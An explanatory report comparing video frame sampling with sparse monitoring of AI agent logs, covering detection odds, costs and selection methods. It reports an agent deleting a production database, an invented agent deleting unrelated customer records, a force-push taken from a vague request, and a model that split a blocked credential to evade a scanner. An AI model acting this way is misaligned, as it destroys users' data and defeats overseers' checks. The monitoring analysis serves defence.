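# Frame sampling in video moderation and sparse monitoring of AI agent logs

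## What it means to inspect only part of a record

Frame sampling means checking a video by looking at only some of its still images. Online platforms use it to enforce their rules on violence, nudity, self-harm and other prohibited material, because checking every image of every upload would be expensive and mostly repetitive. People who supervise AI agents face a similar choice. These agents are programs in which a language model carries out a task through many actions, such as editing files, running commands and sending messages. An agent's log may run to thousands of entries, and its supervisors have to decide how much of it to check. In both settings, reviewers draw conclusions about the whole record after inspecting only part of it.

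In an invented example, an uploader cuts four seconds of real violence into a sixty-second cartoon, from second 23 to second 27. Mux, a company that hosts video for other businesses, offers a moderation service that by default checks one image every ten seconds. It would check this video at 0, 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 seconds. All six images would show the cartoon, and the video would pass.

Suppose a user asks an agent to fix a failing software test, and the agent's log has forty entries. At entry 23 the agent deletes a folder of customer records unrelated to the test. Entry 24 is the computer's confirmation, and the agent then returns to the fix. A checker that reads every tenth entry sees a file read, an edit, a test run and a closing message that the test now passes, none of which is cause for concern.

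Both cases have counterparts in the news. In 2019 the paediatrician Free Hess drew attention to self-harm content inside children's videos, as CBS News' *YouTube Put On The Defensive After Doctor Finds Suicide Tips* recounts. In one cartoon, the inserted clip began four minutes and forty-five seconds in, according to a parent cited in The Week's *Warning over ‘suicide guide’ hidden in YouTube cartoons*. On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a small software company, in a single call to the company's cloud provider. The founder, Jer Crane, said this took nine seconds, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. Tom's Hardware reported that the agent had been working on a routine task.

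### Frames, steps and the measures of a monitor

A video is a series of still images called frames, and its frame rate is the number of frames shown per second, commonly 30. The sampling interval is the distance between inspected points, measured in seconds for a video and in steps for a log. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, describes how some of its customers build their own video checks. A program decodes the file, takes frames at a chosen interval, such as every half second, sends each one to an image classifier, and stores the resulting labels and confidence scores. The operator also needs to set a threshold, the score above which a frame counts as a suspected violation, and a lower threshold flags more borderline material.

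*TrajectoryDB* (Zheng and Yang, 2026) describes an agent as a loop. The model receives the conversation so far and produces a response. If the response contains a tool call, which is a request to run a command or use some other program, the surrounding software carries it out and feeds the result into the next round. The full record of one run is the trajectory, or agent log. In this report, a step is one entry in that record, which can be a message, a piece of reasoning, a tool call or a tool's output. *TrajectoryDB* counts a whole model request and the execution that follows as one step, so step counts from different works are not always comparable. A monitor is a system, often another language model, that reads some or all of a trajectory and scores it for misbehaviour.

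Recall and the false positive rate measure how well a moderation system or a monitor performs. Recall is the share of violations that it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. Suppose a monitor checks 1,000 agent runs, 10 of which contain a violation. It flags 8 of those 10, and it also flags 20 of the 990 harmless runs. Its recall is 80 per cent and its false positive rate is about 2 per cent, but 20 of its 28 flags are false alarms because harmless runs are so much more common. Some developers prefer to give the false negative rate, the share of violations that the system misses, which is 100 per cent minus recall. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports this rate for the automated check inside the company's coding agent.

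Both numbers depend on what counts as one item. The violent insert in the cartoon fills 120 frames. If a system flags only one of them, its recall is 1 in 120, or under 1 per cent, when counted by frames, and 1 in 1, or 100 per cent, when counted by videos. Counting by frames can also make a system look better than it is. An image classifier may recognise every violent frame it is given, so its recall would be 100 per cent in a laboratory test on single frames. The same classifier misses the cartoon when it receives only one frame every ten seconds.

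### Why operators skip most of the record

At 30 frames per second, one minute of video holds 1,800 frames, and most differ very little from the frame before. Video compression depends on this similarity. *Codec-guided Selection Cheaply Removes Redundant Frames for Video LMMs* (2026) explains that an encoder stores a frame as a prediction from other frames plus whatever the prediction got wrong. A model that examines the decoded frames one by one doesn't benefit from this compression, because each near-duplicate adds more tokens. Tokens are the small units of data that a model processes, and their number usually determines the price.

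Alibaba Cloud lists a standard check of video images at 60 US cents per thousand calls. If each frame counts as one call, checking every frame of a one-minute video at 30 frames per second costs $1.08. Checking one frame per second costs under 4 cents, and checking one every ten seconds costs about a third of a cent. For a platform that takes in a thousand hours of video a day, the daily bill comes to $64,800, $2,160 or $216 respectively. Google also passes video to its Gemini models at one frame per second by default, although some recent versions can instead select which parts of a video to load.

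Agent operators face the same arithmetic, though neighbouring steps resemble each other far less than neighbouring frames do. A check that runs before each action also delays the agent, so Anthropic exempts whole classes of action from its classifier. These include file reads and text searches, which cannot change anything, and edits inside the user's project, which the user can review later through version control. People who must approve every action stop looking closely at what they approve, which is why Anthropic built an automated check.

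Financial auditors have long had a rule for this trade-off. The PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the standard on sampling from the US body that oversees company auditors, lets an auditor accept some uncertainty after weighing the cost and time of examining everything against the harm of a wrong conclusion. If the harm would be too great, the auditor does not sample. Auditors examine every item that could by itself contain a serious misstatement, and sample from the rest. Anthropic's arrangement is similar in that shell commands and web requests always go to the classifier. The rule works well if the dangerous items can be recognised in advance by their type. Deletion commands usually can be, but nobody can tell which frames of a cartoon are violent before looking at them.

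### Coverage, recognition and context misses

A violation can get past a checker in three ways, and each calls for a different repair.

A coverage miss happens when nobody inspects the harmful part. In both invented cases, the harm fell in a gap in the sample. The violence lay between the frames at 20 and 30 seconds, and the deletion lay between entries 20 and 30. A better classifier would not have helped, because it would not have received the evidence either. *Shot-Aware Frame Sampling for Video Understanding* (2026) points out that if the sample leaves out the frame with a brief anomaly, even a strong model cannot reliably infer the anomaly from the surrounding frames. Sampling at even intervals makes the problem worse in videos that mix long static shots with short events, because most of the sampled frames are near-copies from the static shots. The remedy is to sample more often or choose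 better points to sample.

In a recognition miss, the checker inspects the harmful part but fails to flag it. Suppose the cartoon had been sampled every five seconds. The frame at second 25 falls inside the violent insert, but it shows a blurred movement, and the classifier scores it below the threshold. In an example Anthropic gives from agent logs, a user asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or set of proposed code changes). The agent decides on a force-push, a command that overwrites the existing history of the code. The classifier correctly identifies the force-push as dangerous but allows it because it treats the user's vague request as consent. Reading more of the log would not have changed this verdict, but a better classifier or a stricter rule about what counts as permission might have.

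A context miss arises when parts of a record look harmless separately but are harmful together. A video might show a street door with its number, then a photograph of a woman, then a card with the words "home by six most nights". A system that scores each frame alone would detect only a building, a portrait and a line of text, but a stranger who sees all three can learn where and when to find her. For agents, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a real case from the company's internal use of a model built to work alone for long periods. After a security scanner blocked the model from using a credential, the model handled the credential in pieces, so that the whole never appeared in one place where the scanner could match it. Each step could pass on its own, so a checker that scores steps one at a time can inspect every step of such a log and still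 miss the violation.

These categories can overlap. If a sample includes the street door and the portrait but skips the card, the failure is one of both coverage and context, and the operator needs both repairs. The division is still useful because it shows what a larger sample can achieve. Auditors make a similar distinction. Under AS 2315, sampling risk is the chance that a sample leads to a different conclusion from the one a full examination would give, and it shrinks as the sample grows. Nonsampling risk covers everything else, including an auditor's failure to recognise a misstatement in a document they examined, and it would remain even if they examined every item.

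The standard also cautions that an auditor who samples recorded purchases cannot discover purchases that nobody recorded, and the same limit applies to any record. All three kinds of miss involve violations that left some trace in the video or the log. If an agent starts a program whose later actions the log does not capture, no way of reading the log will reveal them.

### Stopping, finding and estimating

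How much a miss matters depends on whether the monitor is meant to stop a harmful act in progress, find it afterwards, or help estimate how often such acts happen.

Stopping a violation is the most demanding use of monitoring, because the verdict has to arrive before the damage. In the PocketOS case a single call did the damage, so a check could have helped only before that call ran. Anthropic's classifier judges each action it receives before the action executes. In an October 2026 update to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the company announced that this automated review would become the default for new sessions in most of its apps on several subscription plans. Any step that such a check skips is unguarded. A violation that builds up over many steps leaves more time to intervene. After the credential incident, OpenAI added a monitor that reviews the whole trajectory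 as it grows and can pause the session so that the user can decide whether to continue. However, this kind of monitor can see only the steps taken so far, and a preparatory step may look innocent until a later one reveals its purpose.

Finding a violation afterwards is easier in that respect, since the complete record is available and the reader can take more time over it. *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026)]] 

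describes existing agent monitors as working either during a run or after it. OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents worked after the fact, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand, which noted that faster review could eventually allow checks before an action. Late discovery still has value. A platform can take the video down, a company can cancel a stolen credential, and developers can turn the incident into a test for the next model, as OpenAI did. But a sample finds only the violations it lands on, and the owner of a deleted database gets little comfort from the news that the sample was representative.

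Sampling is best suited to estimation. Google's *Transparency Report* gives YouTube's violative view rate, the percentage of views that go to videos that break the rules. To estimate it, YouTube samples views, sends the videos to reviewers and aggregates their decisions. Facebook (2019) described a similar measure, called prevalence, and compared it to testing air quality from samples of air. Because the sample consists of views, a post with a million views is a million times more likely to be included than a post with one, which is what the company wants from a measure of exposure.

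Facebook also listed four reasons why people still see harmful content. The company may detect it only after people have seen it, people may see it while a review is under way, the review may reach the wrong decision, or nobody may detect or report it. The first two would harm viewers even if the system eventually flagged every violation, so high recall alone does not show that a system prevents any harm.

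A random sample can measure how common violations are while leaving most of them undiscovered. Suppose an operator has a million agent runs, 2,000 of which contain a violation, a rate of 0.2 per cent. The operator picks 10,000 runs at random and has careful reviewers read each one in full. They can expect to find about 20 violations, and the resulting estimate will usually fall between 0.11 and 0.29 per cent, which is precise enough for the operator to notice if the rate doubles. Even if the reviewers make no mistakes, about 1,980 of the 2,000 violations will remain undiscovered. The estimate also depends on reading the chosen runs in full and judging them accurately. Reviewers who read only every tenth step would miss brief violations and underestimate the rate. An automated reviewer with 80 per cent recall and a 1 per cent false positive rate would flag about 116 of the 10,000 runs, 100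 of them harmless. An operator who counted every flag as a violation would estimate almost six times the true rate.

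## How often to look: sampling rates in video moderation

A moderation service can sample frames at a fixed rate or take a fixed number from every video. At a fixed rate, longer videos yield more frames. One frame per second gives 120 frames from a two-minute clip and 3,600 from an hour-long video. If the service instead takes 16 frames from every video, the sampling interval grows with the video's length, from 7.5 seconds in the clip to 225 seconds, nearly four minutes, in the hour-long video.

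Sampling a fixed number of frames per video makes the bill predictable, since every video costs the same to check. It also suits models that accept only a limited number of images at once. But brief violations become harder to catch as the video gets longer.

### The chance of catching a brief event

Suppose a violation lasts *d* seconds and the service takes a frame every *D* seconds. Start a clock when the violation begins. If the timing of the violation has nothing to do with the timing of the frames, the wait until the next frame is equally likely to be any length between zero and *D*. The frame catches the violation if the wait is shorter than *d*. When *d* is smaller than *D*, this happens with probability *d/D*. When *d* is as long as *D* or longer, the next frame always arrives in time. In one line:

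chance that at least one frame lands on the event = the smaller of 1 and *d/D*

At one frame per second, a half-second flash has a 50 per cent chance of appearing in the sample, and at two frames per second it always appears. A single inserted frame in a video that runs at 30 frames per second lasts a thirtieth of a second, so its chances at those two sampling rates are only about 3 and 7 per cent. The four-second insert in the cartoon described earlier has a 40 per cent chance of appearing if one frame is sampled every ten seconds.

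With a fixed count of *N* frames in a video of *L* seconds, the interval is *L/N*, and the chance of catching the event becomes *N* × *d/L*, again up to a limit of 1. Sixteen frames catch a four-second event about 53 per cent of the time in a two-minute video and about 2 per cent of the time in an hour-long one. Adding harmless footage around an event therefore makes it less likely to be caught.

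These figures are upper limits on recall, because the classifier still has to recognise the frames it receives. If it recognises 80 per cent of violent frames, a half-second flash sampled once per second has a 40 per cent chance of detection. A longer event may be sampled more than once. At the same rate, an event of 1.5 seconds yields one frame half the time and two the other half. The second frame improves detection less than an independent one would, because frames from the same scene look alike and a classifier that misses one will often miss the other.

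The formula also depends on starting at a random point. Many services start at the first frame instead, and the 40 per cent then applies across a large collection of videos whose violations fall at arbitrary moments, not to repeated checks of one video. If the operator checks the cartoon every ten seconds from its first frame, it will pass every time. If the operator picked a new random starting point for each check, each would have its own 40 per cent chance of catching the violation. An uploader who knows which moments are checked can also place a violation between them.

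Even spacing is a good choice when nobody is trying to evade the check. If the operator instead drew 16 moments independently at random from the two-minute video, the chance of catching the four-second event would fall from 53 to 42 per cent, because some frames would land close together and leave larger gaps elsewhere. The exception is a violation that repeats in step with the sampling. If a half-second flash recurs every ten seconds and the video is sampled every ten seconds, either every frame lands on a flash or none does, so the chance of catching anything is 5 per cent however long the video runs. With six flashes at unrelated moments, the chance would be about 26 per cent.

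### Rates in use

Amazon Rekognition's video moderation service samples two frames per second by default, according to AWS's *How to decide between Amazon Rekognition image and video API*. That is the highest default among the services described here. One frame per second is common, and is the default for livestreams at Hive, a company that sells moderation models, according to its *Visual Moderation*. WebPurify (2025), another moderation company, takes a frame every second, every five seconds or every ten seconds, depending on the client's tolerance for risk and its budget. A 30-second fight will appear in the sample at any of these three settings, so WebPurify's view that a client can choose a lower rate without giving up too much safety holds for long scenes. A two-second violation, however, has a 40 per cent chance of appearing at five-second intervals and a 20 per cent chance at ten.

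Several services sample at a fixed rate but switch to a fixed number of frames for long videos. AWS's general-purpose video models, Nova Lite and Nova Pro, receive one frame per second for videos of up to 16 minutes and 960 frames in total for longer ones. In an hour-long video, the frames are 3.75 seconds apart, and the chance of catching the half-second flash falls from 50 per cent to 13 per cent. Stream's *Video Moderation* describes a moderation service for chat and social apps that similarly takes one frame per second by default and fewer on long videos, so that the sample still spans the whole video. This leaves no large part of the video entirely unexamined, but the gaps between frames still grow as videos get longer.

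The limit can be much lower. In Moderation API's *Analyze videos*, the default interval is one second, but the default maximum is ten frames per video, so the maximum limits sampling in any video longer than about ten seconds. By default, the service spreads the ten frames over the whole video. A one-minute video gets a frame every six seconds, and a ten-minute video, the longest the service accepts, gets one a minute. If a customer turns that option off, the service takes frames from the start at one-second intervals and covers only about the first ten seconds. Moderation API tells customers to split videos over ten minutes into segments. Splitting also raises the sampling rate, because each segment gets its own ten frames. A customer who split a ten-minute video into ten equal segments would get 100 frames, six seconds apart, at ten times the price.

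Research systems use fixed counts too. *SAFELENS* (Nahin, Askari and colleagues, 2026) describes a staged moderation system that received between 2 and 20 frames per video, at no more than one per second. The AI-generated clips in the main test averaged about six seconds, so the system could receive a frame for nearly every second of video. The real videos averaged about a minute, so 20 evenly spaced frames would be three seconds apart. Accuracy on clips this short is weak evidence of accuracy on a ten-minute upload, where the same 20 frames would be 30 seconds apart. In *Detect NSFW content and profanity*, FastPix tells customers that its sampling works best on short videos and asks them to consider whether they need to moderate long ones at all.

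The following table applies the formula to a two-second violation, assuming even spacing and a classifier that never fails.

| Sampling | One-minute video | Ten-minute video | One-hour video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two frames per second (AWS, Rekognition) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| One every five seconds (WebPurify, middle setting) | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| One every ten seconds (WebPurify, lowest setting) | 20% | 20% | 20% |
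| One per second, at most 960 (AWS, Nova) | 100% | 100% | 53% |
| One per second, at most 20 (Nahin and colleagues) | 67% | 7% | 1% |
| One per second, at most 10 (Moderation API) | 33% | 3% | not accepted |

The sampling interval matters only for what appears on screen. WebPurify transcribes the soundtrack and checks the words separately, and Stream offers this as an option, so a threat spoken between two sampled frames can still reach the text classifier.

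### What a higher rate costs

AWS's undated comparison gives prices for two ways of moderating the same 200 videos, which together run for 4,271 minutes. In the first, the customer sends each complete file to Amazon's video service. In the second, the customer samples frames and sends them to Amazon's image service. At two frames per second, the 200 videos yield 512,567 frames.

| Method | Amazon's moderation charge | Computing | Total |
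|---|---|---|---|
| Video service | $427.14 | $0 | $427.14 |
| Image service, two frames per second | $512.57 | $164.23 | $676.80 |
| Image service, one frame per second | $256.28 | $82.12 | $338.40 |

The video service charges by the minute and the image service by the frame, so which is cheaper depends on the sampling rate. On these figures, the two cost the same at about five frames every four seconds. Below that rate the image service is cheaper, and the saving grows quickly as the rate falls. Sampling one frame every ten seconds would cost about $34 for the whole set if computing costs fell in proportion.

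AWS's description of the videos is not quite consistent. The longest ran for 45 minutes and 60 per cent ran for less than two minutes, so they could total at most 3,840 minutes. The comparison still holds, because all three totals rise in proportion to the minutes checked.

The unit prices behind it were $0.10 per minute of video and $0.001 per image. Wring's *AWS Rekognition Pricing Guide*, from a company outside Amazon, still listed both in July 2026. It also lists a minimum charge of one minute per video, which changes the result for short clips. The video service charges 10 cents for a 15-second clip. Sampling that clip twice a second and sending the 30 frames to the image service costs 3 cents, plus about a cent of computing, so a platform for very short videos can pay less than half as much this way.

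Other companies charge similar amounts. In August 2026, Google Cloud's *Video Intelligence API pricing* listed the same $0.10 per minute for detecting explicit content in stored video, after 1,000 free minutes a month, and $0.12 for live streams. At Alibaba Cloud's price for video images, checking two frames per second would cost about 7 cents a minute if each frame counts as one call. Long videos can become expensive at a fixed rate. Rekognition accepts files of up to six hours, according to *Amazon Rekognition FAQs*. At two frames per second, a six-hour file gives 43,200 frames, and the video service charges $36 to check it.

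Speed also matters, particularly if the platform wants a verdict before anyone watches. In AWS's comparison, the video service took an average of 35 seconds per video and the image method took 156. For videos shorter than 90 seconds, the image method was faster, taking 8 seconds against 24, because the video service queues jobs before starting them. AWS found that sampling at intervals longer than five seconds could make the image method six to ten times faster, but warned that inappropriate content might then fall between the samples. The image method also lets a customer stop at the first bad frame instead of paying to analyze the rest.

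More customers now have to choose a sampling interval themselves. AWS closed Rekognition's streaming video feature to new customers on April 30, 2026, and suggests the image service as one alternative, according to its *Amazon Rekognition feature availability changes*. Moderation of stored video is unchanged.

AWS compared the accuracy of the two methods only at two frames per second, where they gave similar results because they use the same underlying model. It priced sampling at one frame per second but didn't measure what that rate misses. The formula can partly estimate these misses, but only if the operator knows how long violations usually last.

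In an invented example, half of a platform's violations last 20 seconds, 30 per cent last three seconds and 20 per cent last half a second. A perfect classifier would catch 90 per cent of them at one frame per second, 70 per cent at one frame every five seconds and 60 per cent at one every ten seconds. Sampling every ten seconds instead of every second therefore cuts the number of frames by nine tenths and still catches two thirds as many violations, but five sixths of those are the 20-second scenes. The chance of catching a half-second violation falls from 50 per cent to 5. An operator who looked only at overall recall would not notice this, and one whose violations were mostly brief would lose a much larger share of its recall.

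### Where denser sampling stops helping

Once the interval between frames is shorter than the event, the formula gives 100 per cent coverage. More frames can still give a classifier more attempts at detecting the event, or show a movement more clearly. Two studies give some idea of how much this helps, though both concern physical hazards rather than platform moderation.

In *HomeSafe-Bench*, Pu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can recognise dangerous actions by household robots, such as putting metal in a microwave. They used 438 videos, made with a physics simulator and a video generator. Their detection system samples one frame per second until a small model flags a possible risk, then samples faster. For the second rate, they tested 1, 2, 5 and 10 frames per second. A warning earned 100 points if it came after the danger became visible and at least 0.2 seconds before the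 harm became unavoidable, and fewer points if it came later.

The average score was 23.46 at one frame per second, 25.00 at five and 24.88 at ten. Pu and colleagues conclude that five frames per second is the best setting, and that beyond it redundant images add false alarms. The peak is less certain than this suggests, because a single video going from no points to full marks would move the average across the 438 videos by 0.23, and the scores at five and ten differ by only 0.12. Warnings fell in the best time window for 13.70 per cent of videos at one frame per second and 16.21 per cent at ten, so a tenfold increase in the rate produced timely warnings for only about 11 more videos.

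All of these scores are low out of 100, and the sampling rate explains little of that. Pu and colleagues attribute most of the models' remaining errors to missed objects and faulty reasoning about what would happen next, both of which are recognition misses. The system's speed was another limit. It took 3.1 seconds on average to respond, so reducing the interval from 0.2 seconds to 0.1 could barely affect when a warning arrived.

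How much time a monitor has depends on the hazard. *Same Clip, Different Moment* (2026) examines how well AI models warn of danger in real footage, mostly from dashboard cameras. In 490 dashcam clips, the median time from the annotated start of the hazard to the accident was 1.7 seconds, and 92 per cent of the accidents happened within three seconds. Sampling one frame every ten seconds would catch a 1.7-second window only 17 per cent of the time, while sampling one frame per second would always catch it at least once.

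A frame sampled during a hazard may still come too late, because a warning has to leave time to react. If a driver needs one second, only the first 0.7 seconds of a 1.7-second hazard are useful, and one frame per second catches that part 70 per cent of the time. For a monitor that has to stop something, *d* is the time from the first visible sign to the last moment a warning would help, minus the time the monitor needs to decide. A platform that reviews a finished upload can count the whole length of the violation. The annotated start of a hazard is also approximate. In 29 per cent of the 120 dashcam clips that people rated, most of the raters had issued a warning before it.

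The same study includes a small test of the sampling rate. Three leading models judged 84 five-second windows twice, once from 11 frames and once from 31, or roughly two and six frames per second. Claude Opus 5.5 reached the same decision both times on 86 per cent of the windows, Gemini 4 Argon on 92 per cent and GPT-6 Astra on 95 per cent. Some disagreement would have occurred anyway, since the models did not always repeat their answers when given identical frames. The result fits the formula, because even the lower rate puts three or four frames into a hazard of median length. The test therefore compares a few views of an event with many, and does not support using intervals longer than the event, which save a moderation service the most money.

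The corresponding test for moderation would need videos with the start and end of every violation marked. The operator would run one classifier over them at several intervals and compare its recall with the value given by *d/D*. The remaining misses would be coverage misses if recall matched the formula, but many would be recognition misses if recall fell well below it. Yelp (2024), which samples frames to classify uploads in close to real time, ran experiments to choose its own setting. Before any frame reaches the classifier, the company also blocks uploads from users whose activity looks suspicious, which reduces the load without changing the interval.

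## Which frames to look at: keyframes, shot changes and learned selection

A moderation service can also choose frames by their content, taking more from busy stretches of video than from still ones. Researchers have tested most of these methods on question answering, not moderation. A model receives the chosen frames and answers questions about the video, usually multiple-choice. Accuracy in this section therefore means the share of questions answered correctly, unless otherwise noted.

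A comparison between two methods means little unless both get the same number of frames, because extra frames alone improve accuracy. In *From Label Priors to Task Evidence* (2026), a model correctly answered 52.6 per cent of the questions in Video-MME, a widely used test set, when given 8 evenly spaced frames, and 60.5 per cent when given 32.

### Keyframes in the compressed file

The simplest method is to select the video's keyframes. These are frames that the encoder periodically stores whole, instead of as predictions from other frames, so that playback can start there. A program can list the keyframes without decoding the video and then decode each one separately, so this method takes very little computation.

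The value of sampling keyframes depends on where they fall. Lee and Kim (2026), in *RAPID*, explain that widely used encoders insert a keyframe at each scene change they detect, because the frames before a cut are little help in predicting the frames after it. In the cartoon with four seconds of real violence, the encoder would probably place a keyframe at second 23, where the real footage begins. *EKO* (2021) describes encoders that place a keyframe about every 250 frames regardless of content, which is no better than sampling at arbitrary moments. At 30 frames per second, that is one keyframe every 8.3 seconds, so the chance that one falls within the violent footage is 48 per cent. Keyframe placement depends largely on the encoder's settings, which the uploader controls unless the platform re-encodes the file.

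Footage without cuts yields few keyframes. *Codec-guided Selection Cheaply Removes Redundant Frames for Video LMMs* found that keyframes alone gave a model one to three frames per clip on short, mostly single-shot clips. Accuracy was about 13 points lower than when the model received two frames per second.

The same study's own selector, CodecSelect, uses more of the information in the file. For every frame, it reads how large the encoder's prediction error was and how much of the picture the encoder stored without reference to other frames. It adds up these two measures and the time elapsed since the last chosen frame, and takes a new frame when the total reaches a set level. It includes time because the two measures only capture change between nearby frames, which is very small during a slow pan even as the view gradually becomes a different one. A version that took only the frames with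 the most change left gaps of more than two seconds in a third of the videos, and its accuracy was slightly lower.

On short clips, CodecSelect did no better than the same number of evenly spaced frames. On LongVideoBench, a set of questions about videos up to an hour long, it scored 67.4 per cent and even spacing scored 66.5, a difference of about 12 questions out of 1,337. Its main advantage is that it works out how many frames each video needs, whereas with even spacing someone has to decide that beforehand.

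### Finding the cuts

A shot is a continuous run of frames from one camera, and a cut is the point where the next shot replaces it. A service can look for cuts in the decoded frames instead of relying on the encoder. The classic method compares histograms. A histogram records what share of a picture's pixels falls into each band of brightness or colour, and ignores where in the picture those pixels are. The procedure has four steps:

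1. For each frame *t*, compute *H<sub>t</sub>(b)*, the share of pixels in each band *b*.
2. Add up the differences from the previous frame over all bands: change at *t* = Σ |*H<sub>t</sub>(b)* − *H<sub>t−1</sub>(b)*|. The result lies between 0 and 2.
3. Mark *t* as a possible cut if the change exceeds a threshold.
4. Keep the mark only if the change is a local peak, well above the change at neighbouring frames.

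For example, suppose pixels are sorted into four bands from dark to bright. One frame has 10, 20, 30 and 40 per cent of its pixels in these bands, and the next has 50, 30, 15 and 5 per cent. The differences are 40, 10, 15 and 35 percentage points, which add up to a change of 1.0. Two neighbouring frames in a steady shot might differ by 0.02, so a threshold of 0.3 easily separates the two cases.

The peak test keeps fast camera movement from being mistaken for a cut. A quick pan might produce changes of 0.40, 0.45, 0.50, 0.45 and 0.40 in five successive frames. All five exceed the threshold, but the middle value is only 1.2 times the average of the other four, while the cut in the example is 50 times the usual level. The open-source program PySceneDetect has a similar test. According to scenedetect's *Detectors*, its adaptive detector by default marks a cut only when a frame's change exceeds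 three times the average of the two frames on each side. That detector measures changes in pixels, though, and the program has a separate one for histograms.

The method can fail for several reasons. *Shot boundary detection method based on a new extensive dataset* (2021) lists flashes and camera or object movement as common difficulties. Two different pictures can also have the same histogram. *Constrained speaker diarization of TV series based on visual patterns* (2018) reduces that problem by dividing each picture into blocks and comparing histograms block by block. Gradual transitions are harder to detect than cuts. If a one-second dissolve joined the two frames in the example, the total change of 1.0 would be spread over 30 frames, at about 0.03 each, which is barely above the ordinary level.

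*Cricket stroke extraction* (2019) notes that a low threshold creates false cuts and a high one misses real cuts. Missed cuts are more serious for moderation, because a missed cut can leave a whole shot unchecked, while a false cut only adds one more frame to check. A moderation service therefore has good reason to set the threshold low.

### One frame per shot

With a list of shots, a program can take one frame from each, such as the middle one. This works well for the doctored cartoon because the violent insert is a shot of its own. If the detector finds the cuts on both sides of the insert, the sample always includes a frame from it.

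Sampling one frame per shot can miss short events in unedited footage. Suppose someone films a party on a phone for ten minutes without stopping, and a fight breaks out for 20 seconds. The video is a single shot, so its one frame has about a 3 per cent chance of showing the fight. Sampling a frame every ten seconds would be certain to catch it. Livestreams and security footage have the same problem.

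Sampling the middle frame of each shot can also miss very short inserts. PySceneDetect by default ignores any cut within 15 frames of the last one. If a violent insert lasts ten frames, the program registers the cut into it but not the cut back to the cartoon. It treats the insert and the cartoon that follows as one shot, whose middle frame will probably show the cartoon.

The codec study also tested one frame per shot on long videos. On Video-MME, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 67.0 per cent with this method, which used an average of 196 frames per question. The model scored 71.3 per cent with 654 evenly spaced frames, but that comparison is unfair because it had many more frames. A better comparison comes from *FORTE*, in which Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave the same model 64 evenly spaced frames and measured 67.7 per cent. The two studies differ in other details, so the 0.7-point difference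 means little. Still, one frame per shot used three times as many frames for no visible gain, probably because it gives heavily edited videos far more frames than they need and uncut videos far too few.

Clustering does not depend on cuts. A program groups frames that look alike and keeps one from each group, so a scene that returns five times need not take up five frames. *From Captions to Keyframes* (2025) points out that older clustering tools, such as VSUMM and Katna, ignore frame order and need the number of groups set in advance. In *KFS-Bench* (2025), clustering matched or beat even spacing on all four sets of questions when a 7-billion-parameter model received 32 frames. With 64 frames, it beat even spacing on one set, matched it on one and did worse on two.

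### Matching frames to a question

Shot detection and clustering choose frames by how they look, while learned selectors estimate which frames will be useful. Lee and Kim describe SCSampler, an early learned selector, as a small network trained on features of the compressed file to pick out the clips that matter for recognising an action. *EARS* (2026) credits AdaFrame, another early system, with helping to show that a few frames chosen by content could match or beat dense sampling on a tight budget. Many newer selectors need no training of their own. They use a general model that scores how well an image matches text, so they can look for whatever a question describes.

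Later work often uses the method of Tang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Keyframe Sampling for Long Video Understanding*, as a baseline. It takes a video, a question and a number of frames, *M*. It samples one candidate frame per second, and an image-text model called BLIP scores each candidate against the question. The goal is to choose the *M* frames that maximise

total relevance score + *λ* × coverage

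where coverage measures how evenly the frames spread over the video and *λ* sets how much that counts. Finding the best set exactly is too difficult, so the method uses a shortcut. It compares the average of the *M* highest scores with the average of all scores. If the gap is large, the relevant material stands out and the method takes those *M* frames. Otherwise it cuts the video in half, gives each half *M*/2 frames and repeats the test on each, down to a set depth.

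In one of the paper's examples, the question is how many outfits a man wears, and the method has to choose eight frames. It divides the video into quarters, takes the two highest-scoring frames from each of three quarters, and divides the last quarter again.

Coverage matters most when an answer depends on several moments. When Tang and colleagues took only the highest-scoring frames instead of evenly spaced ones, accuracy rose from 58.9 to 62.4 per cent on LongVideoBench but fell from 64.4 to 63.7 per cent on Video-MME. They explain that LongVideoBench often asks about a single moment, while Video-MME often asks about things spread over the video, such as how many times something happens. The adaptive method was more accurate than even spacing on both benchmarks.

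It can still concentrate on too few moments. In *KFS-Bench*, with 64 frames and the 7-billion-parameter model, it did better than evenly spaced frames on questions about one scene but about two points worse on questions about several. This could matter for moderation because a context miss also depends on several scenes. A selector that finds the photograph of the woman but drops the street door and the card with her hours would miss the violation. *Q-Frame* (2025) adds that picking frames for their relevance does not preserve the order of events or the causal links between them.

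Huang and colleagues address another limit, which is that a selector can only choose from the candidate frames. The formula *d/D* from the previous section therefore applies to the candidates too, however good the scoring is. Their system, FORTE, uses half of its scoring budget on evenly spaced frames. It then predicts the scores of the remaining frames from their neighbours, and uses the other half where the predicted score is high or the gap between scored frames is wide.

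FORTE measures coverage by adding up log(1 + gap/*τ*) over all the gaps between chosen frames, including those at the start and end of the video, where *τ* is the gap that even spacing would give. For one frame in a 60-second video, *τ* is 30 seconds. A frame in the middle scores 1.39 and a frame at second 10 scores 1.27. If relevance and coverage have equal weight, FORTE chooses the frame at second 10 only if its relevance score, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at least 0.12 higher. Frames can therefore cluster around strong evidence, but each further frame in the same place adds less coverage.

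The prediction step assumes that relevant material lasts long enough to affect the scores of nearby frames. That is reasonable for a scene in a kitchen, but a half-second flash between two scored frames does not affect either score.

The table gives comparisons at equal frame counts. The rows come from different studies and models, so only the two percentages within a row are comparable.

| Selector | Questions | Frames | Even spacing | Selected |
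|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodecSelect | Short clips | Set per video | 66.0% | 66.0% |
| CodecSelect | LongVideoBench | Set per video | 66.5% | 67.4% |
| Adaptive Keyframe Sampling | LongVideoBench | 64 | 58.9% | 62.7% |
| Adaptive Keyframe Sampling | Video-MME | 64 | 64.4% | 65.3% |
| Adaptive Keyframe Sampling | LongVideoBench, several scenes | 64 | 54.2% | 52.1% |
| FORTE | Average of four sets | 8 | 51.4% | 58.3% |
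| FORTE | Average of four sets | 64 | 60.3% | 66.1% |

Selection helps when the question specifies what to look for. FORTE with 16 frames did as well as even spacing with 64, and *MarKey* (2026) reports gains of about four points even at 128 frames. But a poor selector can reduce accuracy. When Huang and colleagues limited scoring to one frame per ten seconds of video, a selector called BOLT reached 63.4 per cent on Video-MME, 4.3 points below even spacing.

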